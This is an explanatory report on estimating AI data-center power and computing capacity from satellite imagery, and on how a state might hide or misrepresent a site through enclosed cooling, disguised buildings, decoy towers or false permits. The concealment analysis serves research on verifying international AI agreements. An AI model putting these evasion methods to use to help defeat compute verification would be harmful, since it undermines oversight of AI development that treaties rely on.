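# Hiding AI data centers from imagery analysts: camouflage, decoys and building design

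## What an AI data center looks like from above, and what hiding one would mean

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The largest can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the buildings need fans to remove it, as well as transformers and generators for power. This equipment shows up well in satellite pictures. Analysts count and measure it to estimate how much power a site can use, then use that figure to estimate how much computing the site can do.

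A state that wanted to keep a site secret, or to mislead others about its size, would have to thwart imagery analysts. It could put the cooling equipment under a roof, make the building look like a factory, or build decoy data centers elsewhere. How effective these measures would be depends on how a data center works, what each kind of satellite sensor records, and what the analyst is trying to find out.

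### From the substation to the cooling fans

Electricity usually arrives from the grid at 110 kilovolts or more. According to *The Anatomy of AI Power*, an on-site substation then lowers the voltage to between 11 and 35 kilovolts. From there, the current passes through switchgear, which routes power and cuts it off when something fails, and an uninterruptible power supply, which carries the load until backup generators start. Some sites also burn natural gas in their own turbines, as OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, did at first while it waited for a larger grid connection.

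The route ends at the server racks, which set AI data centers apart from older ones. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a research group that tracks the largest sites, uses Nvidia's NVL72 rack as its example. The rack holds 72 AI chips in a cabinet a little over two meters tall that occupies about half a square meter of floor. Its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, while racks in other data centers commonly use about 10. Blown air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the room.

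The last step is heat rejection, the transfer of a building's waste heat to air, water or ground. Most sites use chillers, which cool water by refrigeration. A water-cooled chiller usually stands indoors and transfers the heat to a second loop of water, which runs out to a cooling tower where evaporation removes the heat. An air-cooled chiller stands outdoors and needs no tower because its fans pull air across coils of hot refrigerant. Where the climate allows, a site can instead use a dry cooler, an outdoor radiator with fans and no refrigeration. An operator could also release warm water into a river, though the Clean Water Act regulates this in the United States.

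The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, is the fullest public guide to how AI data centers look from orbit. The data halls are the biggest buildings on the site, with flat and often pale roofs. They look much like warehouses, but warehouses have trucks and loading bays around their edges. Cooling towers appear as blocks topped with round fans several feet across. Air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with a grid of small fans on top. Backup generators, mostly diesel, form rows of thin rectangles along the walls and have no fans. An American substation is an open gray lot with steel frames and transformers.

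That last description doesn't apply in every country. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, and analysts can identify it only by the cables coming out. Operators in the United Arab Emirates may put their substations indoors because of the heat. So in some countries, one of the main visible parts of a data center is already hidden under a roof for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

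Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation to tell a data center from a warehouse or a factory. The main building alone is weak evidence. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, an analyst from the Federation of American Scientists identified three substations, a row of gas turbines, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The analyst conceded that the main building might not have been recognizable without them.

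### How big these sites are

Analysts describe a data center's size by its IT power, which is the electrical power drawn by servers and network equipment, or by its total facility power, which also includes cooling and other building loads. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the total facility power capacity divided by the IT power capacity. Epoch AI's record for Abilene in March 2026, when two buildings were running, gives 206 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 288 MW for the whole facility, a peak PUE of 1.4. The ordinary PUE that companies publish is an average over months of use and tends to be a little lower, because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days.

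The unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI calculates a site's H100e by dividing the number of 8-bit operations its chips could perform each second at full speed by 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>, the figure for a single H100.

Epoch AI lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. With cooling and other loads they come to 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand. These are capacities, and average use is typically 60 to 80 percent of them. The five largest by IT power are:

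| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon installs its own Trainium chips and Abilene runs on Nvidia's. Even with a perfect measurement of a site's power, an analyst can't be sure of its computing capacity without knowing which chips are inside.

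Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The group focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them American, and misses many smaller ones, so the gap in coverage is not evidence that sites are being hidden.

Those smaller sites matter because a state that wants to hide a data center need not build one as large as Colossus. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a facility of 10,000 H100e would draw about 10 MW and have a floor area of roughly 2,000 square meters, about the size of a large supermarket. Colossus 2 draws more than a hundred times as much power.

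### Four kinds of imagery

Electro-optical imagery is the familiar kind, which records reflected sunlight at visible and near-infrared wavelengths. Analysts can recognize the parts of a data center at about 50 centimeters per pixel, but they need 30 centimeters or finer to count the fans on a chiller. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 meters per pixel, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Cloud and smoke block the view, and the images don't show anything indoors.

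Thermal infrared imagery records the heat that surfaces radiate, so it works at night. The sharpest commercial thermal images have a resolution of 3.5 meters and come from HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu put into commercial service on June 29, 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Each pixel covers about 12 square meters of ground, which is fine enough for an analyst to pick out a warm bank of chillers but far too coarse to count its fans.

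Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and combines the echoes collected along the satellite's path into an image. It works day or night and through cloud. The image depends on the shape, roughness and metal content of the objects below, not their color. The best commercial radar satellites resolve details of half a meter or less.

Multispectral imagery records several broad bands of light, and hyperspectral imagery records hundreds of narrow ones, which lets an analyst tell materials apart, such as green paint from leaves. But these images show less spatial detail. Pixels in hyperspectral satellite images are typically about 30 meters across, so a single pixel may blend a roof with the parking lot beside it.

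Public work on data centers has relied almost entirely on electro-optical images. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal, radar and spectral imaging as subjects for further research.

### Finding, identifying, measuring, and telling whether a site runs

"Detecting" a data center can mean four different things, and a deception that defeats one of them may leave the others untouched.

Finding an unknown site is the hardest task to do from imagery alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists' guide, electro-optical imagery is poorly suited to it because the buildings can be too generic to identify without a known location. Epoch AI mostly starts from news reports, company announcements, permits and social media posts. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county, found a large patch of freshly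 cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A secretive government would first suppress the announcements and permits, leaving analysts to search the whole country.

Identifying a suspicious building as a data center is easier than finding it, because the analyst can study one place closely and check older images of it. Equipment now under a roof may have stood in the open during construction, and images of the foundations sometimes show how the rows of racks will run. A large site takes around two years to build, and anyone can later search the archived satellite images from that period, so a disguise would have to hold from the first clearing of the ground.

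Analysts next estimate capacity in megawatts, mainly from the number and size of the cooling units. This step needs the most detail, so it is the easiest of the four to disrupt.

A finished hall may hold no working chips, so analysts need separate evidence that the site is running. In its entry for Abilene in March 2026, Epoch AI judged that two buildings that looked complete were not fully operational, partly because few cars were parked beside them. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst puts little weight on vehicles because they show only that staff are probably present. Heat is better evidence. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that thermal images show when cooling systems start up, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu is selling this service to investors, and it illustrates the claim with an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale,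 Texas, but does not report how often such calls prove right. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones, but this is of little help over a country that closes its airspace.

Camouflage makes a real facility hard to see or makes it look like something else. A decoy is a false object or site built to be mistaken for a real one. Enclosed cooling means placing heat-rejection equipment inside, behind or under a structure so that it is not visible from above. Military planners have long combined such methods, most famously under the Soviet and Russian doctrine of *maskirovka*, which also includes feints and false information.

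Each of these affects the four tasks differently. Epoch AI can find and recognize Amazon's standard data centers, but it cannot measure their capacity with its cooling model because they have no obvious fans outside. A government could deliberately create the same problem by enclosing the cooling equipment at a declared site. That might be enough if it didn't mind others knowing about the site and only wanted them to underestimate its capacity. A hall disguised as a metalworks could escape identification for years, but if an informant supplied the address, a thermal image might still show that something inside was running day and night. A decoy with real chillers along its walls could pass as a data center and lead analysts to a false capacity figure, but it would stay cold unless its owner heated it. To keep a large site wholly secret, a state would have to defeat either finding or identification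 in every image that anyone takes.

### Why anyone would look

Some of the interest in imagery of data centers is ordinary curiosity about rivals. Owners' statements are unreliable and can be exaggerated. The Emirati company Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and in late August the steelwork was at best nearly done, so the announcement was premature unless Khazna meant something unusual by it.

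The more serious reason comes from proposals to limit AI by international agreement. Most of them would control chips, because code is much harder to track. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that moves every cluster of more than 16 H100e into declared, monitored facilities. Inspectors can do nothing about a facility they do not suspect exists, and each side would want assurance that the other was running no secret project. The draft therefore commits both countries to using their own intelligence services to check for such projects, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, and lets members request inspections at short notice. Of eight such proposals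 that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance.

Satellite imagery could not enforce a limit of 16 H100e, which is about two servers' worth of chips and would fit in a closet. It can help only with much larger clusters, and how well it would work against an owner trying to hide one is an open question. Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment under-investigated and are very uncertain about what it could achieve.

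Nobody has publicly documented an AI data center hidden from imagery by enclosure, disguise or decoys. That is only weak evidence that none exists, since a successfully hidden one would leave no public record. Any estimate of the chances of hiding one therefore has to rely on indirect evidence: checks of power estimates against known sites, tests of how well people and software identify data centers in images, calculations of the heat a site must release, working buildings that happen to show little equipment, trials of sensors against camouflage, the history of disguised factories and wartime decoys, and the judgments of researchers who have studied how to verify an agreement.

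## How analysts estimate power from cooling units, substations and buildings

How far a disguise could distort an estimate depends partly on how accurate the estimate is without one. Analysts have been sizing data centers from satellite images since at least 2024, and the owners of a few sites have since released their own figures. Most of the estimates were fairly close to those figures. The worst known error, a factor of about four, came from mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another.

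### From a commercial database to a public one

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers, was tracking AI sites this way by March 2024. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) compared the power available at more than 3,500 North American data centers with what forecast chip sales would require. They used satellite images to study individual clusters, and wrote that they could follow the size of OpenAI's largest planned cluster "quite accurately" from its buildings, generators and evaporation towers.

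SemiAnalysis' *AI Datacenter Model*, the product built on this work, at first covered more than 4,000 sites. The firm combined images with property records, power use and public-records requests, and was training image-recognition software to speed this up. The current version, the *Datacenter Industry Model*, covers more than 6,000 sites, and the firm uses computer vision to help read their size, capacity and construction progress. The firm added China in September 2026. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates for the country differed by a factor of 15, and estimates that its data centers of all kinds total more than 24 gigawatts. Clients pay for the site-by-site figures, so outsiders can't easily check them.

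Epoch AI published a similar database, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, on November 4, 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 sites, all in the United States. The hub had grown to 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and now has 99. Epoch AI publishes its formulas and some of its errors, so its method is the one outsiders can examine.

### From fans to megawatts

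Analysts can estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment because the site has to remove heat as fast as its chips produce it. An operator has little reason to install far more cooling than the chips need, and can't run the chips for long with less. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group looks at cooling because it often has little direct information about a site's power.

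An analyst first decides what kind of cooling equipment is in the picture, then counts the units and the fans on each one. For some equipment the diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit matter too. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from these visible features. It uses one model for air-cooled chillers, based on the number of fans, and another for cooling towers. Two formulas then turn the count into power:

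IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the servers, such as power supplies and lights. Because of this extra heat, the cooling system must handle more than the IT power, though less than the total facility power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at sites run by very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has evidence for another value.

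The least certain number is the capacity per unit. How much heat a chiller or tower can remove depends on its fan speed and the temperatures of the water and outside air, none of which is visible in an ordinary photograph. Epoch AI says that, based on the specifications alone, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure.

### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the method with Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Its picture shows one building with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the caption gives the model's output as 210.5 MW of cooling. As a check, Epoch AI cites an air permit with a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry rule of thumb, every 3 gallons per minute count as one "cooling tower ton," or 4,396 watts of heat:

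144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The comparison doesn't work as the caption describes it, even though the two figures differ by less than one percent. The draft permit (Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy, 2025) lists 144,480 gallons per minute as the total for 14 towers in two buildings, with 28 fan cells at 5,160 gallons per minute each. Seven towers would have half that flow and could remove about 106 MW of heat.

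The model was almost exactly right if the 210.5 MW covers both buildings, but too high by a factor of two if it covers only one. It more likely covers both, because the site's entry in the hub, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, gives 79 MW of IT power per building. That is plausible for a building with about 105 MW of cooling but much too low for one with 210 MW. However, the entry also draws on the permit, so it doesn't establish what the model originally produced.

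If one building has a cooling capacity of 105 MW and a peak PUE of 1.2, its cooling overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, so the formula gives an IT power of 88 to 105 MW. Epoch AI's figure is lower, at 79 MW. Spare equipment would explain the difference, since the formula gives 79 MW if one of the seven towers is a reserve and the overhead is 1.14. Multiplying 79 MW by the peak PUE of 1.2 gives a total facility power of about 95 MW per building.

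Even with the permit, an analyst has to estimate the heat, using a rule of thumb that assumes the water cools by about 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius) as it passes through the tower. If it cooled by 15 degrees Fahrenheit, the same flow would carry away 318 MW instead of 212 MW. An analyst who knows exactly how many towers a site has and how much water runs through them could therefore still be wrong about the heat by 50%.

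### From megawatts to chips

To get from power to computing, Epoch AI first estimates the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside the AI servers, such as storage and network switches.

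For the Nvidia H100, Patel and colleagues worked out these additions in detail. The chip is rated at 700 watts. Its share of the rest of the server adds about 575 watts, and its share of storage, management servers and switches brings the total to 1,389 watts. A site with 150 MW of IT power could therefore run:

150,000,000 W ÷ 1,389 W ≈ 108,000 H100s

The ratio is nearly the same at a real site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 100,000 H100 equivalents and 139 MW of IT power at xAI's first Memphis site in September 2024, or 1,390 watts per H100 equivalent.

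If the 150 MW were total facility power instead, a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave only 107 MW for the IT equipment, enough for about 77,000 H100s. News reports and company statements often give megawatts without specifying IT or total facility power, so an analyst's estimate can be off by about 30,000 chips, apart from any error in reading the imagery.

The type of chip matters more. Scaling three of Epoch AI's site records to 150 MW gives:

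| Main chips | Site | Computing at 150 MW of IT power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 108,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | Stargate Abilene, first building | 185,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Huawei Horinger | 71,000 |

Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip in a building from what the owner was buying about three months before it opened. It estimates that the first building at Google's Omaha site has computing power equivalent to 40,000 H100 chips and that the third, which opened in mid-2026, has the equivalent of about 111,000, though both have 79 MW of IT power. If Google had filled the third building with older chips, the 111,000 figure would be far too high, and nothing on the outside of the building would show it.

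### How close the estimates come

Epoch AI reports that in two cases it obtained a site's true cooling capacity and found its cooling model's estimates "near-perfect." Omaha is presumably one of the two, so the confusion over its number of towers matters for judging that check. In other cases Epoch AI compared the model's results with a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the results fell between 77 and 118 percent of the reference.

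That range somewhat understates the error to expect at a new site. The largest error was bigger before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, and a model adjusted to fit a set of sites will usually do better on those sites than on new ones. The reference values are also partly estimates. Epoch AI's further analysis is a better guide to a new site. It suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would be between 71 and 140 MW at four sites in five.

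Estimates can still vary considerably when analysts use several sources. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total facility power of each building at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Its entry for the site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, gives the IT power of each building as 103 MW. On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW in total, which is six times 103. That supports the 103 MW figure but hardly tests the cooling model, because the site's developer, Crusoe, had already reported the same number for each building.

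xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, provides a better test. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 air-cooled chillers in an image from August 22, 2025. They estimated about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers on September 8 and also arrived at 200 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. SpaceX, now the site's owner, later stated in a stock-market filing that the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power." Elon Musk had already posted about the cluster on X, so neither group was working blind, but both published their power estimates before the filing appeared.

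How closely the estimate matches the filing depends on what SpaceX meant by "compute power". Epoch AI takes it to mean the AI servers alone, and adds storage and networking to reach 239 MW of IT power. On that reading, the estimate from the chillers was 16 percent too low. The result was similar in June 2026, when estimates of IT power were about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the gas turbines, compared with 946 MW from the filing after the same adjustment.

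The method has also exposed an exaggerated claim about capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, satellite images in January 2026 indicated only 350 MW of cooling at the site, despite claims that it had reached a gigawatt.

The owners of all these sites left the cooling equipment in plain view. The error figures are for ordinary commercial buildings and would understate the error at a site whose owner was trying to mislead analysts.

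### Misread fans at Fairwater and a wide range at Colossus

Epoch AI's method made its worst error at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook the large round fans beside the first building for cooling towers, and its model estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI rejected that estimate as unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the building at 369 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter of the first estimate, based on sources such as company statements and permits.

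The mistake is understandable because Fairwater's fans look much like those on Omaha's cooling towers from above and are only slightly larger. According to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*, Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, which blow air over metal fins containing water in a sealed loop. Omaha's towers use evaporation, which removes far more heat per fan than dry air can.

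A rough calculation reproduces Epoch AI's Fairwater error. If Omaha's 210.5 MW covers 28 fans, each fan accounts for 7.5 MW. Scaling that up for the larger fans and multiplying by 172 gives about 1.6 gigawatts, close to Epoch AI's first estimate. If the 210.5 MW covered only 14 fans, the same calculation would give 3.2 gigawatts. Assuming Epoch AI used much the same model for both sites, the error is further evidence that the Omaha figure was for two buildings.

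Fairwater's floor area showed that 1.5 gigawatts was too high an estimate for one building. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes three buildings with a combined area of 1.2 million square feet, or about 37,000 square meters each if they are equal in size. Patel and colleagues estimated that server rooms typically take up 30 to 40 percent of a data center's floor, which would be around 13,000 square meters per building. At 100 to 140 kilowatts per rack, 1.5 gigawatts would require 11,000 to 15,000 racks, leaving about one square meter for each, including aisles. At 369 megawatts, each rack would have between 3.5 and 5 square meters.

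An owner could exploit this confusion. Disguising a dry cooler as a cooling tower would make a site's power look several times higher than it is, and disguising a cooling tower as a dry cooler would make it look much lower. Floor area might reveal the overestimate, as it did at Fairwater, but it would help less with the underestimate, since a large building that uses little power is not unusual.

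The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's power estimates for xAI's first Colossus site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and describes this as in line with the published capacity of 300 MW. But the range is so wide that the owner could have added or removed 100 MW without contradicting it.

In September 2025, Epoch AI saw that xAI had removed some air-cooled chillers at Colossus and was adding large cooling towers. By February 2026, xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers, and the towers did all the cooling. An image taken partway through such a change can show disconnected equipment beside equipment that is not yet running, and a simple count would include both.

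### What substations, generators and floor area add

Analysts can also estimate power from electrical equipment. They can compare a substation with another of known capacity, or look up its rating in a utility's documents. The Federation of American Scientists did both at Colossus. On a satellite image, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had labeled one substation as 8 MW and a planned one as 150 MW. A third, unlabeled substation was about the same size as the second, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW. The utility's statements list the three at 8, 142 and 150 MW. The inference was accurate, but the utility had already announced the extra 150 MW in May 2025, well before the image was taken.

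Those substations deliver 300 MW in total, but Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 340 MW, excluding cooling. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, notes that Colossus had gas turbines as well as its 300 MW of grid power, so an estimate based on the substations alone would have been too low.

Ontiveros and colleagues found neither a substation nor turbines in their image of Colossus 2, because xAI was generating the electricity at a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi and sending it over medium-voltage lines. They could explain the arrangement because they knew xAI had acquired the plant. A government trying to hide a data center could use the same layout, but it would also have to conceal or bury the lines.

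Substation capacity can closely match the power a campus's buildings need when the grid supplies most of it, as at Abilene. Epoch AI lists two substations there, one of 200 MW and one of 1,000 MW. Eight buildings at 147 MW each would need 1,176 MW, just under the combined 1,200 MW. The on-site gas turbines would be a poor guide to the campus's power needs, because Cleanview, using permit documents, puts their initial capacity at 360 MW, less than a third of what the eight buildings need.

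Backup generators used to be a more reliable clue, because operators often bought enough of them to power the whole site. Epoch AI warns that at the largest AI data centers, backup capacity is increasingly well below peak power. Where an air permit exists, it lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, but the equipment on site may not match the permit. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. Satellite images showed 12 in October.

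Floor area is the weakest of these measures, as Huawei's campus near Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The roofs in the South and West zones were crowded with cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. In the North zone, one roof had three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor had no visible cooling equipment. They concluded that the North zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. They estimated 286 MW of IT power for the four finished buildings with dense cooling. An estimate based on floor area would have counted the North zone's buildings at the same rate as the others.

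This reasoning is sound for a company that isn't hiding anything, but if Huawei had put the North zone's cooling indoors or under a false roof, the analysts would have seen the same bare roofs and drawn the same conclusion. Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious fans either, so Cottier and Bye had to assume that Huawei hadn't built the North zone in a similar way to take its bare roofs as a sign of low power.

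Cooling capacity can also be well above actual use, as at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 216 MW of IT power once all four buildings are running, compared with the 286 MW suggested by cooling capacity. The lower figure seems to be based on a report that only about 76 percent of the racks in the area were occupied, since 76 percent of 286 is 217. Three buildings were operating by August 2026, with an estimated 170 MW.

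Cottier and Bye looked at the cooling towers for signs that those buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts," which appear because the satellite records different colors at different moments and the fan moves in between. Neither sign is enough to determine the load, but both are harder to fake than a parked car, and an analyst can check them against thermal images.

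Cottier and Bye estimate the computing capacity at Horinger at 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Neither Huawei nor the Chinese government has an evident reason to publish the true figure, so this estimate, unlike those for Abilene and Colossus 2, may never be tested.

### Hiding two towers at Omaha, or adding two

To see what a small deception at Omaha would achieve, suppose that Google had hidden two of the 14 towers at the first two buildings, or had put up two fake ones, and that an analyst counted the visible towers. The figures below start from the 158 MW and 88,000 H100e that Epoch AI gives for the two buildings, and assume that every tower contributes equally and that computing rises in proportion to power.

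| | Towers counted | Cooling (MW) | IT power (MW) | Computing (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two towers hidden | 12 | 180 | 135 | 75,000 |
| No deception | 14 | 210.5 | 158 | 88,000 |
| Two false towers | 16 | 241 | 181 | 101,000 |

Each tower changes the estimate by about 11 MW, so hiding two towers or adding two false ones shifts it by 14 percent. That is well within the method's normal error, a factor of 1.4 either way, which gives an estimate of 158 MW a range of 113 to 221 MW even when nothing is disguised. Google could hide four towers before the true power reached the top of the analyst's stated range, and would have to add six false ones before it fell below the bottom.

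The hidden share would matter even though it is a small percentage of the total. Two towers correspond to 23 MW of IT power and more than 12,000 H100e, which is larger than the whole 10 MW facility that Koopmanschap and Barten considered. A small AI data center may be easiest to hide from this method within the error margin of a large, known one.

Hiding both towers at the same building would be riskier. The estimate for that building would fall from 79 to 56 MW, and an analyst would see five towers there and seven on its twin. Epoch AI pays attention to such irregularities. In May 2026 it noted that the towers at Omaha's third building were "spaced apart in an unusual way," though it still estimated the building's power at the usual 79 MW.

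The substation would probably not reveal the change, because operators leave spare capacity and an analyst can't read its load from a picture. The air permit would, because the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy lists all 14 towers individually, from B1CT1 to B1CT7 at the first building and from B2CT1 to B2CT7 at the second. Anyone who counted 12 or 16 would know that something was wrong. Searching for Google's name doesn't help an analyst find the permit, since the department's public notice names the applicant as Westwood Solutions LLC, at an address on North 114th Street. Real additions create further paperwork, and the department's successor, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, has published notice of a construction permit for the same site.

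Older images would provide a second check for hidden towers. Epoch AI has an image from July 2024 in which the second building had three towers in place and the rest had not yet been installed. If Google had later roofed over two towers, earlier images would still show them, unless the roof went up first. Analysts could check for false towers by looking for turning fans and, in cold weather, vapor.

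The permit is the strongest of these checks only because Nebraska, which issued it, has no part in Google's plans. A national government hiding its own data center could keep the permit secret or issue a false one listing 12 towers.

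## How well undeclared data centers can be found in imagery

Analysts could use permits to detect a false count of cooling towers at Omaha, and permits also help them find sites. Without them, outsiders would have to search a whole country, and the public evidence on how well that would work comes mainly from one small software test.

### How trackers find sites now

Epoch AI's researchers usually start from a published lead, as in Madison County, and use images to find the exact buildings. When that fails, they use AI tools to search permits and similar documents for a more precise address, and this often works.

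Analysts sometimes find a site in imagery without a tip. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. But they were already studying a place where data centers cluster, so this is weak evidence of how well they could search a whole country.

*Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT*, a set of working notes on tracking AI from public sources, describes an attempt in May 2025 to follow construction of the Stargate campus in Abilene. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted photos and named the town. Google Earth's images dated from 2021 and 2023 and showed hardly any development. The author bought a recent image for $200, received it 90 minutes later, and confirmed the location by comparing the image with videos of the site. The notes conclude that satellite imagery seems most useful for confirming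 clues gathered elsewhere.

Price is part of the reason. The seller charged $8 per square kilometer, with a minimum order of 25 square kilometers. At that rate, imaging China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $77 million, and the images would soon be out of date. Few private researchers could pay that, but a government with its own satellites doesn't have to. How public trackers search is therefore a poor guide to what an intelligence agency could find.

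### Why an unlocated data center is usually not a hidden one

Epoch AI calculated its coverage figure of 46 percent, as of December 3, 2026, by comparing the computing capacity at its listed sites with a world total based on chip sales. The 90 percent confidence interval for the share outside the database is 21 to 70 percent.

Epoch AI's database covered only 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media. Coverage tripled as Epoch AI expanded the database from 13 sites to 99 using the same kinds of public sources. Some of the added sites were new, but others had presumably been visible already and Epoch AI had not yet studied them.

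Ownership records support this explanation. Koopmanschap and Barten compared two of Epoch AI's datasets. The sites in one held 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, while the other traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to specific companies. So Epoch AI knew who owned most of the chips it hadn't located. Of the 4.5 million chips not traced to specific companies, it attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. That leaves enough untraced chips to fill a large secret site, but most chips without a known location are probably in ordinary buildings that no tracker has examined, including many sites under 100 MW, which get less press.

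Sales records could locate many more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Both governments would have to cooperate, because the method relies on customer records from companies such as Nvidia as well as the size of the biggest sites. Even then, the untracked 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, enough for thirty sites with 10,000 chips each.

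### Doubts about searching from scratch

The Federation of American Scientists' analyst considers many data center buildings too generic to recognize without a known location, and gives other reasons to doubt that imagery can find them. Recent high-resolution images are hard to get. A finished data center changes little from month to month, so comparing old and new images won't draw attention to it. Fans and chillers look different across companies and countries, and a substation next to a large building may serve something else. Software could in theory search the images, but it would need a great many training images, and the analyst describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present."

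In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) worry that data centers may be hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings in satellite imagery. They suggest that cooling equipment may be the key difference.

Some of these objections apply less to a well-funded searcher such as a state, which can take its own pictures. A state can also look for data centers during construction, which the Federation's analyst considers the best use of satellite images because building work alters a wide area over many months. A searcher could use free Sentinel-2 images to list every large new building site in a country, then buy or take sharper pictures of only those sites. This would miss chips installed in existing buildings, and the searcher would still have to work out which of the new buildings were data centers.

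Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing resources behind AI, raised a different objection in late 2024, about measuring sites rather than finding them. According to the Federation, they argued that satellite imagery is of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because analysts can't easily determine the number and type of chips or the power consumption from it. The Federation's analyst concedes that imagery can't show the chips, but replies that analysts can use it to verify construction and broadly estimate capacity.

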